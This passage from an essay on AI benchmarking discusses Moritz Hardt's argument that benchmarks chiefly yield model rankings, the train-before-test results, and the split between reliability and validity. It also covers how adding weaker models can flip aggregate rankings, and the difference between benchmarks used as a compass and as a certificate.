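Some popular indexes already follow this approach in part. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index that sorts most of its tests by kind of work, such as knowledge work, coding and science. A buyer whose work resembles those tests will probably find the scores more useful than a profile of memory and attention. If the work changes, the buyer needs either new tests or some idea of which abilities the old ones required.

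### Ranking models without naming abilities

In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (2025), an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that the main scientific product of benchmarks is a ranking of models. His best evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled images that was central to AI research in the 2010s. Researchers built another dataset, ImageNot, to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, the ranking stayed the same, although accuracy doesn't carry over reliably even between similar datasets.

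Rankings of language models are less stable, which Hardt partly attributes to differences in training data. A weaker model may simply have prepared better for the test. His remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task-specific data first. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The rankings became much more consistent, and the table of scores was "essentially rank one", which means that it roughly followed the formula

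score = number for the model × number for the benchmark

One number per model was nearly enough to reproduce the results, which could suggest that measuring abilities separately is of little use. But fine-tuning may teach part of the target ability as well as the format, so the results show what models can learn rather than what users get. Differences in model size could also explain the single ranking, as in the factor analyses.

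Hardt's remedy itself reduces impurity, because familiarity with a type of test is an auxiliary demand and equal preparation makes that demand more similar for all models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) produced a similar effect without training data, making the model rankings on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, much more similar. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* summarised Hardt's view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". That view is compatible with isolating abilities, although his case for rankings doesn't require it.

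Paul argues in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* that rankings need only reliable scores, while claims about capabilities also need evidence of validity. When researchers paraphrased questions, the order of models hardly changed. But scores could collapse on new kinds of test, as from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. That collapse didn't last, and it doesn't show which ability the earlier models lacked, because ARC-AGI-3 added several demands at once.

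Reliability alone supports only claims about which systems do better on the test. Using picture-puzzle scores to rank systems by reasoning ability also requires evidence that differences in perception didn't determine the order.

Combining rankings from several tasks can also make the order of two models depend on which other models are included. Suppose a model earns a point for each rival it beats on each of three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads by 2 points to 1. Two weaker models then join, finishing behind both A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A now has 6 points and B has 7, although neither model has changed. Hardt notes that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can change rankings in this way. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) proposes replacing the single ranking with a small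 set of rankings for different uses, such as technical accuracy in Turkish or creative writing in Portuguese.

### Evidence and purpose

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* points out that defenders and critics of benchmarks often discuss different properties of the same test. Defenders value it as a compass that shows which direction is better, while critics reject it as a certificate that a system has some ability. A developer choosing between two training methods needs a compass, but a hospital that wants a model to read prescriptions needs a certificate for that job. If the model misreads a prescription, its developer needs separate tests of vision and medical knowledge. More data can't settle which of these purposes a benchmark should serve.

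Designers cannot determine from data alone whether counting is part of analogical reasoning, or whether note-taking is one of the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 targets. They have to choose a definition of the ability and state it before they interpret the scores.

AI researchers can test whether human categories fit machines in ways that psychologists can't. For example, they could train copies of a model on one working memory task and see whether the copies improve more on other working memory tasks than on unrelated tasks in the same format. If they don't, the label "working memory" is probably misleading for that model.

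Researchers could also test whether scores on isolated abilities predict success at jobs that no test had covered, and whether they do so better than an equal number of whole-task scores. Hou and colleagues' comparison with a leaderboard for tool use was a start, but it covered too few models to settle the matter.
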